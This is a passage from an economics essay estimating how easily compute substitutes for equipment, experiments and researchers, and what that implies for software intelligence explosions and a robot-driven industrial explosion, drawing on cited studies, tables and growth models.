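A few economists have separated information technology (IT) from other capital. Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2019), in *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, use records of French firms' spending on hardware and software between 1995 and 2007. Like Raval, they look for price differences with outside causes, here in the price of software relative to wages.

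They also allow for large firms using more IT relative to their other inputs than small firms do, which they think is because IT helps coordinate a big organisation. Without this adjustment, a firm that bought more IT because it had grown could appear to be replacing other inputs with cheaper IT.

The closest estimate of substitution between compute and equipment comes from Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*. They directly estimate the elasticity of substitution between IT and other physical capital by comparing changes in prices with changes in cost shares across nine broad industries in the United States and 11 European countries. Their IT category includes communications equipment as well as computers and software. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Information Technology Substitution Revisited*, estimate the same elasticity for 59 US industries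 from 1998 to 2009, but they infer it from how output varied with the amounts of IT, other capital and labour.

With three or more inputs, the elasticity can depend on which price changes. If robots become more expensive, a warehouse may hire more people and buy more software. If software becomes cheaper, it may adjust quite differently. Both groups therefore use the Morishima elasticity, which measures how the ratio of two inputs responds when the price of one changes and the firm can adjust everything else.

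| Inputs compared | Study | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Software and all other inputs | Bontadini and colleagues | 0.39 |
| IT and all other inputs | Lashkari and colleagues | 0.39 (0.48 in manufacturing) |
| IT and all other inputs | Bontadini and colleagues | 0.82 |
| IT and other physical capital, when the price of IT changes | Bontadini and colleagues | 0.61 |
| IT and other physical capital, when the price of the other capital changes | Bontadini and colleagues | 0.54 |
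| IT and other capital, when the price of IT changes | Zhang and colleagues | below 1 |
| IT and other capital, when the price of the other capital changes | Zhang and colleagues | 1.19 |

The two studies that separate IT from other capital both find that when IT becomes cheaper, firms use more of it, but not enough to raise its share of spending relative to other capital. Their results differ when equipment becomes more expensive, as it would in a shortage of robots. One study's σ of 1.19 implies that firms would cut back on equipment enough to spend less on it relative to IT, while the other's σ of 0.54 implies that they would spend relatively more.

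The lower figure is probably safer. Zhang and colleagues' first estimates ranged from 0.24 in mining to 1.57 in professional services, and in about 30 per cent of their observations, adding more of some input appeared to reduce output. They then kept only versions of the formula that avoided this result in at least 70 per cent of observations. The estimates for all industry groups were then between 1.12 and 1.26, so part of the similarity across industries comes from the restriction.

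Bontadini and colleagues left mining, energy and construction out of their estimate because they had no data on land, but a robot economy would depend heavily on all three sectors. Cloud computing also distorts the figures. When a grocery firm rents computing power, the national accounts treat the rent as an ordinary purchase rather than a payment for capital, so the firm appears to use less IT than it does. Bontadini and colleagues think this biases estimates of σ downwards.

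An elasticity of 0.61 may also lead readers to overestimate how much equipment IT replaces. In the study that produced this estimate, a 10 per cent fall in the price of IT leads firms to use about 5.8 per cent more IT and only 0.3 per cent less of other physical capital for the same output, so the ratio between them changes almost entirely because firms add IT. IT makes up only a few per cent of costs, so the fall in equipment would be small even if substitution were easy. The small share also means that nobody has observed an economy in which cheap computing displaced much machinery.

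Most of the IT in these studies also did office work, such as keeping accounts and tracking orders. Payroll software can't replace equipment that lifts crates, so the estimates could be too low for software that steers robots.

To measure σ for robots directly, economists would need to compare firms that face different prices for computing or equipment. Raval could use local wages because workers don't move easily between towns. Chips and robot arms trade on world markets, so their prices differ much less from place to place. Local electricity prices might help, since computing uses a lot of power, but they also affect the cost of running robots and other machinery.

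### Nordhaus's tests

Another approach is to check whether computing's share of income rises as computing grows faster than other inputs, which would suggest a σ above one. Nordhaus used this idea, among others, to test whether the United States was approaching explosive growth. His model has only two inputs, information capital and labour, and counts every other input as labour.

In one simulation, σ is 1.25, labour is constant and technology makes capital 10 per cent more productive each year. Growth looks fairly ordinary for about 70 years and then takes off. Capital receives about 80 per cent of income by the time growth passes 20 per cent a year, so a rising capital share would give some warning.

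Nordhaus published the final version of the paper in 2021. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates three of his tests every month and adds others. The table compares his results with the 1 July 2026 update.

| Sign of approaching explosive growth | Nordhaus | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
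| Faster productivity growth | No | No change |
| Rising capital share of income | Yes, slowly | Strong evidence |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No | Not tracked |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Yes, slowly | Mild to strong evidence |
| Productivity growth that official statistics miss | No | Not tracked |

Nordhaus calculated that capital's share of income would reach 80 per cent only around 2100, give or take 20 years, if it kept rising at its recent rate. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80 per cent of the capital stock. Growth in information capital came mainly from software and other intellectual property, while the share of computers and related equipment had fallen in the most recent years. He estimated that σ between information capital and other inputs was above one overall, but it may have been below one for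 equipment since 2000.

The "strong evidence" in the 2026 column is weaker than it sounds, because the Stanford Digital Economy Lab compares each measure with what would have been likely if its trend had stopped in 2010. A capital share that kept rising as it did before 2010 therefore counts as evidence, even if AI had nothing to do with the rise. The Lab itself sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

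One of the Lab's additions bears directly on whether machines can make machines. It calculates how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to the owners of capital instead of workers, across the whole supply chain. If machines made electronics without any human work, capital owners would receive the whole dollar. Their share has been flat or has fallen slightly.

### The share of income that goes to computers

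Jones and Tonetti look at the share of income that US private businesses pay for the use of computers and other IT. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. Because computing power kept growing, they take the decline as a sign that σ is below one.

How far below one depends on how fast the price of computing fell. In a CES economy where nothing else changes, the share s that goes to computing follows this rule:

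change in ln[s/(1 − s)] = (1 − σ) × change in ln(p_C/p_other)

Here p_other is the price of all other inputs. The table applies the rule to a fall from 4.3 to 3.0 per cent over 24 years.

| Yearly fall in the relative price of computing | Implied σ |
|---|---|
| 3% | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.85 |
| 30% | 0.96 |
| 53% | 0.98 |

The 3 per cent row is close to the official French figures that Lashkari and colleagues use, in which the cost of using IT equipment fell by over half relative to other capital between 1990 and 2015. The 53 per cent row uses Nordhaus's estimate of how fast the cost of a standard calculation fell each year between 1940 and 2014. The same decline in computing's share implies strong complements at the slower rate and nearly Cobb-Douglas inputs at the faster one. If new uses for computers held the share up, the true σ is lower than the table shows at each rate.

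Growth models usually count compute in calculations, while most estimates of σ rely on official measures of IT, which grow much more slowly. If a modeller combines a σ of 0.5 estimated from official measures with the growth rate of raw calculations, output in the model will reach its ceiling too early. The modeller needs the price of a calculation to get a σ that applies to calculations.

AI makes the price even harder to measure because the models keep improving. Bontadini and colleagues find that the list price of using leading AI models fell by about 24 per cent a year between March 2023 and March 2026. After adjusting for capability, they estimate a fall of 38 per cent a year, but because they had only 19 model releases to work with, the true rate could plausibly be between 14 and 56 per cent.

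### Has the data-centre boom changed the picture?

Jones and Tonetti's 3.0 per cent comes from data published in 2024, before most of the boom in data centres. Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* reports that the five largest US technology firms made capital investments of $380 billion in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are roughly double that. It estimates the total will reach $1.09 trillion in 2027, about 19 per cent of all private fixed investment in the United States according to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*.

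This spending has already changed the mix of equipment that businesses own. By July 2026, computers and other information equipment made up as large a share of the value of US business equipment as in the early 2000s, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. That reverses part of the decline that Nordhaus noticed. But the growth of capital as a whole had not sped up by 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts it at 2.7 per cent for that year, similar to the previous four years.

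These figures measure what firms own and buy, whereas Jones and Tonetti measure the share of income that goes to computers. Firms invest because they expect profits, and they can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter warn that the five companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in proportion to their spending. The dot-com boom is a discouraging precedent, since computers' share of income rose during the boom and then fell below its starting point.

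A boom could also happen at any elasticity. Suppose computing earns 3 per cent of income and AI creates so many new uses for it that its weight in the CES formula doubles. Its share of income jumps to 6 per cent and firms rush to build data centres, so the early boom looks the same whatever σ is. Once computing power has quadrupled relative to everything else, the share is 11 per cent if σ is 2 but only 1.6 per cent if σ is 0.5.

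A better test is whether computing's share of income stays high after the new data centres are running and computing has become cheaper. Bontadini and colleagues have some early evidence on software. Its share of income began to rise sharply in 2017, but most of the rise up to 2024 occurred in the industries that produce software. In other industries, the share of digital capital rose only modestly, although the rise was faster when payments for cloud services were counted.

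They also simulate a 10 per cent annual fall in the price of IT, with firms responding as they did before 2020. IT's share of costs reaches zero within 30 years, and labour's share rises. They caution that the simulation can't capture how AI could change the way firms organise production.

### Missing parts, expensive energy and time

When inputs suddenly become scarce, firms must use the machines and designs they already have. After the 2011 Tōhoku earthquake stopped production at many Japanese factories, companies that depended on parts from those factories found few substitutes. Over a few weeks or months, the elasticity of substitution (σ) for a specialised part is close to zero.

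When inputs are hard to substitute, a shortage of one part can reduce output by far more than the part's cost suggests. Suppose electric motors make up 10 per cent of the cost of a packing robot, and the supply of motors halves. A robot maker's output falls by 7 per cent if σ is 1, 9 per cent if σ is 0.5, 36 per cent if σ is 0.1 and 50 per cent if σ is zero.

Energy is a useful comparison because economists have observed its use over decades. John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson find that firms can barely replace energy with capital and labour at first, but can replace more of it once technology has had time to respond. A truck's engine largely determines how much diesel it burns per kilometre, but if fuel stays expensive, manufacturers have a reason to design engines that burn less.

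Computing shows how large such savings can become. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, needed about 150 kilowatts. By Nordhaus's rough calculation, the power needed for a given amount of computation has since fallen by a factor of about 10 trillion. He uses this example to argue that limited resources need not stop growth. The example is less encouraging for physical work, because lifting a crate onto a shelf takes a minimum amount of energy, set by the crate's weight and the shelf's height, that no improvement in design can remove.

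The same distinction applies to compute and equipment. A warehouse that gets unlimited compute can run better software on its existing robots within days. To benefit further, it may need robots with more sensors or lighter arms, which it will buy mostly as the old ones wear out. Bontadini and colleagues average their data over periods of about a decade, so their elasticity estimates of 0.54 to 0.61 include much of this adjustment.

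Suppose compute and robots each make up half of a warehouse's costs at the start. With the existing robots, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.1, so unlimited compute raises output by at most 8 per cent. With robots designed for plentiful compute, σ is 0.6 and output can reach 2.83 times its starting level. If the warehouse replaces a tenth of its original robots with the new design each year, one for one, its maximum output rises from the first limit to the second over ten years.

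| Years after compute becomes unlimited | Robots of the new design | Ceiling on output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.08 |
| 1 | 10% | 1.25 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.95 |
| 10 | 100% | 2.83 |

The ceiling rises only as new robots replace old ones, so how quickly compute can substitute for robots depends partly on how fast factories can build robots. The long-run figure also assumes that the warehouse never adds to its fleet, which is unlikely over ten years. If it also expanded the fleet by 5 per cent a year, the ceiling would reach 4.6.

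## Can cognitive work replace experiments in research?

Research is the only activity for which economists have estimated σ directly at AI firms. Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers' work can replace the computing power that laboratories use for experiments. In most earlier sections, compute supplied the cognitive work and robots were scarce. In AI research, the chips that run experiments are the scarce equipment, because a laboratory can't test a new training method without training a model.

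The answer matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. AI could supply almost unlimited cognitive work, but if that work can't replace experiments, progress would soon depend on the number of chips again.

### Two elasticities from the same data

Whitfill and Wu start from the price-response equation. C_R is the compute a laboratory uses for research and L is its staff:

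ln(C_R/L) = σ ln(p_L/p_C) + constant

This gives a σ of 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. But as AI models grow, a useful experiment may have to grow with them. Whitfill and Wu therefore also count experiments near the size of the largest models. If C_T is the compute for training the laboratory's main models, it can run C_R/C_T such experiments, or some multiple of that if researchers can learn from smaller ones. The equation then has an extra term:

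ln(C_R/L) = σ ln(p_L/p_C) + (1 − σ) ln C_T + constant

The estimate of σ is now −0.10. A CES function can't have a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra cognitive work is useless without extra experiments.

The two results differ because the price of compute relative to researchers falls in one and rises in the other. Over the decade, laboratories' research spending on compute grew relative to their spending on staff. A calculation became much cheaper relative to a researcher, which suggests that laboratories were switching to the cheaper input. But models grew faster than calculations became cheaper, so an experiment at the largest scale became more expensive relative to a researcher. When an input becomes more expensive, firms spend a growing share on it if they can't easily replace it.

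Some invented figures show how much the estimate of σ can depend on whether we count compute or full-size experiments. Suppose the price of a calculation falls tenfold while pay stays the same. The largest models and the laboratory's research compute both grow 1,000-fold, and its staff grows 2.6-fold. Compute per researcher then rises 380-fold, which implies a σ of 2.58. But a full-size experiment now costs 100 times as much, and the number of these experiments per researcher falls by a factor of 2.6, which implies a σ of 0.21.

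### How much weight the estimates can bear

Whitfill and Wu think their 27 observations are more reliable for the version with raw compute. But they also argue against this version, because adding training compute to the equation changes σ a great deal, which shouldn't happen if the version were correct.

That test is weaker than it looks, because laboratories rarely publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every firm and year. They acknowledge that this essentially assumes the number of full-size experiments never changed. Using the ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so with training compute held constant, only staff numbers can vary on the left side. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means only that, at a given level of training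 compute, laboratories didn't employ fewer people when pay rose relative to the price of compute.

The true ratio may be very different. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of released models took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The shares were 23 per cent at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other work. If all of that counts as research, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on research as on final training.

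Getting the ratio of research compute to training compute wrong doesn't affect the estimate of σ if the ratio stays constant, because the equation's constant absorbs the error. If the ratio changes, the estimate can be badly wrong. In the invented example, the σ for full-size experiments would be 0.71 instead of 0.21 if research compute had grown ten times less than training compute, and −0.29 if it had grown ten times more.

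The other data also involve guesswork. Whitfill and Wu had staff costs from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. They estimated the remaining wages from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Their staff counts don't separate researchers from other employees. Relative prices and compute use also followed steady trends for most of the decade, which makes the effect of prices harder to isolate.

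Whitfill and Wu report qualitatively similar results in every check they tried. For raw compute, σ is 1.49 when the data start in 2020 and 2.30 for DeepMind alone, but it falls below one, to 0.89, under a different method of calculating compute prices. The estimates for full-size experiments stay between −0.77 and 0.13, though that stability is not very reassuring if the fixed ratio produces the low figure. When Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in the data, the standard error rises to 0.42, so even a σ of 0.7 is within two standard errors of the main estimate.

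No later study seems to have settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, reviewed the evidence in September 2026 and called the two estimates inconclusive.

### When software progress would explode

Whitfill and Wu put the CES function inside an equation for the quality of algorithms, A:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(C_R, L)^λ

F is the CES formula and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most one, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. φ measures how past progress affects further progress. When φ is below one, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last.

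Suppose AI can now do everything a human researcher does. The laboratory has a fixed number of chips for running AI researchers and another for experiments. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A once the AI researchers greatly outnumber the humans. Whether this feedback leads to an explosion depends on σ. In the table, a is the weight on compute in the CES formula. The last column uses the returns to research, r = λ/(1 − φ), which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

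| σ between experiments and researchers | Condition for an explosion | Returns needed if a = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − a)λ > 1 | r above 3 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | none high enough if φ is below 1 |

If σ is above one, AI researchers can eventually raise research effort without more experiments, so effort grows as fast as their number. Progress then accelerates if the feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If σ equals one, the fixed number of experiments never stops progress, but it reduces the effect of each additional researcher. If σ is below one, research effort reaches a ceiling, and progress could accelerate forever only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers could also have started an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

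In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate r. When they use published papers to measure research effort, their central estimates are above one for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. Their figures for OpenAI's staff and compute imply a value just below one. They estimate that laboratories spend about two-thirds of their research budgets on compute, so with σ equal to one, r would have to exceed three, which is higher than any of their central estimates.

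A large temporary acceleration is possible even if these conditions aren't met. With σ at about 0.83, the value Forethought considers, unlimited AI researchers could speed up software progress about 30-fold.

The condition for σ below one also assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers but not the compute needed for experiments. Davidson argued that the same chips can run more experiments as algorithms become more efficient. If both inputs benefit equally, F grows in proportion to A at any elasticity, and the condition is again φ + λ > 1. If experiments benefit less, they slow progress.

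Whether this works depends on how large an experiment has to be. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms don't increase the number of full-size experiments, because they raise the effective size of the largest models and of the experiments equally. A laboratory could avoid this by no longer enlarging its main models, if it could still learn what it needed from experiments on the smaller ones.

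Past progress gives some reason to doubt that small experiments are enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that new algorithms have mostly helped large training runs. In their extreme case, capability equals min(A, C_T) × C_T, so better algorithms help only until A reaches C_T. After that, the laboratory needs larger training runs to benefit from them. They add that laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were enlarging their models anyway. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work at small scale.

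### Other ways to model research

Some growth models replace the CES function with a product of powers, such as C_R^κ × L^λ, and let new ideas make both inputs more productive. These models emphasize feedback over time, which a CES function alone doesn't describe. But a product of powers is a Cobb-Douglas function, so it assumes σ is one instead of estimating it. Modeling feedback is also compatible with CES, since Whitfill and Wu use a CES function inside a feedback equation.

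Ho and Whitfill describe Philip Trammell's proposal to use a CES function to combine research effort with the current quality of software, at an elasticity of substitution below one. Existing software then limits how much researchers can achieve at once, however many a laboratory adds. In the two models discussed so far, an enormous number of researchers could produce enormous progress almost immediately if σ is one or more. Ho and Whitfill consider Trammell's approach more realistic about parallel work but harder to estimate.

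In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) divides research into many tasks with an elasticity of substitution below one. AI progress lets AI do tasks that only people could do before and lets each chip do more work on tasks AI already does. An intelligence explosion requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to people limit research, while a laboratory whose AI only learns new tasks has to spread the same chips over more of them.

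Tadepalli expresses the two requirements as ratios, each of which has to exceed one:

g_E/g_R and g_f/[(1 − σ)g_R]

Here g_E is the growth rate of AI work per unit of compute, g_f is the rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks, and g_R is the growth rate of research effort. The two ratios have baseline values of 1.07 and 3.45. When Tadepalli varies the inputs within plausible ranges, both ratios exceed one in 49 per cent of simulations. Uncertainty about g_E accounts for 45 per cent of the variation in whether an explosion occurs, while uncertainty about σ accounts for only 2 per cent.

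The elasticity matters little because the human-only share shrinks quickly in the baseline. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, but even with a σ of zero the second ratio would be about 1.35. How quickly the share shrinks is uncertain. Tadepalli infers this from the growing length of tasks that AI can complete and from how research work divides between short and long tasks. The main estimate of that division rests on only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours.

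Tadepalli's σ also differs from Whitfill and Wu's. It measures how well tasks done by AI can replace tasks done by people, and Tadepalli says that no estimate of it exists. In this model, compute runs AI researchers, and there are no experiments. Adding a fixed supply of essential experiments would bring back the ceiling, and σ could then matter much more than the 2 per cent figure suggests.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a small improvement in AI raises research effort today, which lets them avoid choosing a formula for research. By their rough calculation, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration with compute held fixed if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises scores on many tests, raised research effort by at least 15 per cent. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive after the index had risen by 16 points.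 That is about 9 per cent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain.

This approach can show whether progress is accelerating now, even without an estimate of σ. It can't show how long an acceleration would last, because that depends on σ, which determines how quickly the benefit of better AI falls as experiments become scarce.

### Tests with AI researchers

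Experiments on AI systems can measure the trade-off more directly than company accounts. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and human experts eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data. Each participant proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments on a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best human attempts with about 2.3 times less chip time (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37).

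Better judgement can therefore replace some experiments. In a growth model, this gain works like the earlier multiplier on equipment, because each hour of chip time yields more useful results. This gain doesn't show what happens when a laboratory adds cognitive work of the same quality, which σ measures.

In another test, which addresses this question more directly, Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments. It listed more reasons to stop an experiment early and often predicted results. Its chip time became 1.38 times as productive, and total cost rose by 53 per cent. The interval around the 1.38 estimate runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have saved any experiments.

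These problems were also easier than much real research because each had a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency in using chip time fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06 times. The experts could see their scores, so this comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component new to the literature.

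More equipment can be just as useless when good ideas are the scarce input. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), an AI agent wrote research papers using either ordinary graphics chips or eight much more powerful H100s. An automated reviewer gave the papers an average score of 4.51 with the ordinary chips and 4.26 with the H100s. The study concludes that the agent was limited by its ability to design experiments. Inputs with a low σ would also produce this result, since the scarce input determines output.

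A laboratory could estimate σ properly by giving research teams random amounts of staff and compute. Cunningham and colleagues recommend this but expect it to be expensive. They suggest using AI workers in place of people, or simply asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would also need to ask about larger changes, because doubling one input has similar effects at very different elasticities. But managers would then be guessing about situations they had never seen.

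### Counting experiments with robots

Choosing a unit is at least as difficult in physical research. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) asks what would limit science if AI did all the reasoning, coding and analysis better and more cheaply than people. Experiments on physical equipment are an obvious candidate. An economist could count them in robot-hours, trials, or trials at the scale of the final product.

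In an invented example, a firm develops packing robots for ten years while the number and pay of its engineers stay the same. The price of a robot-hour falls to a quarter of what it was, and the firm uses eight times as many. An ordinary trial grows from packing one box to packing a whole order, which takes twice as many robot-hours. A full-scale trial grows from one packing station to an entire warehouse, which takes 16 times as many. The table shows how many trials of each type the firm could run if it used all its robot-hours on that type.

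| Unit | Change in price | Change in quantity per engineer | Estimated σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-hours | 4 times cheaper | 8 times as many | 1.5 |
| Ordinary trials | 2 times cheaper | 4 times as many | 2 |
| Full-scale trials | 4 times more expensive | half as many | 0.5 |

Spending on robots doubles relative to spending on engineers in every row. As with the AI laboratories, this looks like easy substitution if the unit has become cheaper and like complementarity if it has become more expensive. If spending on robots and engineers had grown at the same rate, σ would have been one in every row.

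If the firm added unlimited AI engineers but no robots, its research output would at most double with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 and equal weights, but would grow without limit with a σ of 1.5.

The right unit depends on what the firm needs to learn. One robot can show whether a gripper breaks eggs, so robot-hours or ordinary trials are a sensible measure for that problem. But traffic jams between hundreds of robots may appear only in a full warehouse. A simulation could let the firm study part of that problem at a smaller scale, but the firm would still need some full-scale trials to check the simulation.

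Some trials also take a fixed amount of time. Jaffe and Sherburn note that extra chips let a researcher run more experiments at once, while a longer project allows more rounds of learning from the results. If a firm must run a gripper for six months to see whether it wears out, it can test a thousand designs together but improve on them only twice a year. AI engineers could help by choosing better designs for each round, or by finding an early sign of wear that shortens the test.

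## How fast can the slow inputs themselves grow?

When inputs are complements, the slowest-growing one sets the long-run growth rate, and in a robot economy that input is likely to be equipment or real-world data. Today's growth rates are a poor guide to how fast either could grow once machines do the work. A company that builds a second factory now has to find workers for it. According to Binder, people therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An economy that could manufacture its own workers would have reason to invest far more.

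### An economy that copies itself

In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026), Binder calculates how fast equipment could grow if AI and robots did every job and production methods didn't change. He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection of US steel requirements for 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

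In a hypothetical economy that makes only machines and electricity, factories need 50 machines and 20 units of electricity to make 100 new machines a year. Each unit of electricity requires power plants made of four machines, so the power plants contain another 80. In total, 130 machines produce 100 new ones a year, and the economy can grow by 77 per cent a year. If power plants required twice as many machines, growth would fall to 48 per cent. Electricity slows growth because power plants use machines that could have gone into factories, but it doesn't impose a separate limit on the growth rate.

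Binder does the same for 398 industries. If x lists the output of each industry, the economy has to satisfy:

x = Ux + Wx + gVx

Ux is the goods that industries use up, such as the steel in a car. Wx replaces worn-out equipment, and gVx is the new equipment that lets every industry expand at rate g. The model assumes no consumption. Only one mix of industries can keep growing at the highest possible g, and it contains much more heavy industry than the US economy does. Machinery makes up 17 per cent of output in this mix, compared with 1.1 per cent in the US economy, and construction makes up 19.5 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent.

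Every industry uses inputs in the same proportions as in 2017, so σ is zero between all inputs. The economy can still grow quickly because it makes all its inputs itself.

The table shows how long this economy takes to double as Binder adds one cost at a time. The second column assumes that plants run around the clock except for maintenance.

| Costs included | Plants run as they do today | Plants run around the clock |
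|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and compute to replace workers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining needs twice as much equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

No single cost comes close to slowing growth to today's rates. Consumption slows it most, and people choose how much to consume. Binder argues that competing firms and countries would reinvest heavily, because one that saved everything would, after two years, have twice the production of a rival that started equal but saved only half.

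### Chips, building sites and mines

Robot factories and data centres together make up only about 2 per cent of output in the fastest-growing economy, so Binder doesn't expect chips to limit its growth. But that share depends on how much compute it takes to replace a worker. Binder assumes 10^15 calculations a second, which is the bottom of Bara's range for robots. The assumption is based on an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. The chips and data-centre space to replace one worker cost about $3,300 under Binder's assumption, but would cost $3.3 million at the top of Bara's range.

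If plants run as they do today, raising the cost of robots and compute tenfold lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years. This result is hard to reconcile with Binder's claim in the August essay that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly.

Chips also take a long time to make. A wafer spends about 90 days in an advanced factory, and a new factory needs a long period of testing before it produces much. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, Binder gives every industry its own delays, and growth hardly changes. However, input-output tables treat all of an industry's products as interchangeable, so they can't show whether one type of specialised machine, such as the type that prints circuits on the most advanced chips, would run short.

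Construction delays can slow growth considerably in an economy that doubles every ten months, because materials tied up in a two-year project could have grown about fivefold elsewhere. If every building came into use two years after the economy had put resources into it, growth would fall from 79 to 49 per cent a year. Binder expects shorter delays. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and robot crews could work day and night. Builders also use their materials gradually, so the average delay is only about half the construction time.

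Mines would have to move to poorer deposits. Copper is the tightest constraint among the metals produced in bulk. An economy twice today's size would need 1.4 times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper, and one ten times today's size would need 3.3 times as much. Even so, Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would reduce growth by only about 2 percentage points, because mining is a small part of the economy. Aluminium can also replace copper in most electrical equipment.

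Oil is a bigger problem, since building enough equipment for an economy four times today's size would use up most of it. If plants ran around the clock and costs matched projections for 2030, an economy run entirely on nuclear power would grow by 50 per cent a year, and one using solar panels with four hours of battery storage would grow by 45 per cent. Neither figure includes transmission or backup, and four hours of storage wouldn't power a factory through a winter night.

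These resource estimates stop at ten times today's economy, a size that an economy doubling every year would pass in less than four years. By then, copper mining would be close to the point where the remaining metal is locked inside ordinary rock and takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy to extract. Binder expects new technology to have transformed production before resources run short. If that's right, a forecast for those later years depends on technology that the 2017 tables don't describe.

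### Starting from today's economy

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*, Binder calculates the fastest way to reach that mix from today's US economy without reducing consumption. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start so small. Of the important industries, utilities grow the slowest because they are already large and power plants need a lot of equipment.

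With plants running around the clock, utilities take at least 2.4 years to double. Realistic construction delays and savings rates raise that to four or five years, but the next doubling takes only about two more. Saving more than 70 per cent of output doesn't help, because the industries that make machinery can't expand any faster.

The economy could also convert the buildings and machines it already has. Binder finds that this saves a few months at most. People still need most of what the existing equipment produces, and much of the remaining capital is housing, which is of little use to a factory.

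These calculations assume that AI can do every job from the first day. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That is fair, because they make it hard to argue that factories physically can't reproduce quickly but give no reason to expect that AI will automate all physical work.

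### The industrial-explosion argument

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, that industry could double many times once machines no longer need people to work with them. Their estimates of the speed are much simpler than Binder's. In one, the number of automated factories can double every two years, but a quarter of them make other goods, so the stock grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles in about 2.5 years. In another, a $100,000 robot works five times the hours of an employee on $50,000 a year and pays for itself in under six months.

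The number of robots can take longer to double than a robot takes to pay back its cost. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, start from a similar payback time of five months. They lengthen it to between one and two years, because the economy would also have to build the factories that make robots, and building a factory in weeks would be extremely expensive. After allowing for cheap AI labour, they settle on about a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

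These estimates are not independent evidence for a doubling time of about a year. They all assume that AI can already control robots well, and Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest one of their two methods.

The main disagreement is over whether growth then speeds up. Binder's economy grows at a constant rate because its technology never improves. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect growth to accelerate, since a larger industrial base would run more AI systems, which would make production more efficient. Davidson and Hadshar use past cost reductions in other industries to estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, the first three would last a year each, the next three six months each, and the three after that three months each. If this pattern continued without limit, the number of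 robots would become infinite after six years.

Construction delays would prevent that. In a simple model from *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, new equipment comes into use after a delay of τ years, and a is the rate at which equipment would grow without the delay. The growth rate then satisfies:

g = a × e^(−gτ)

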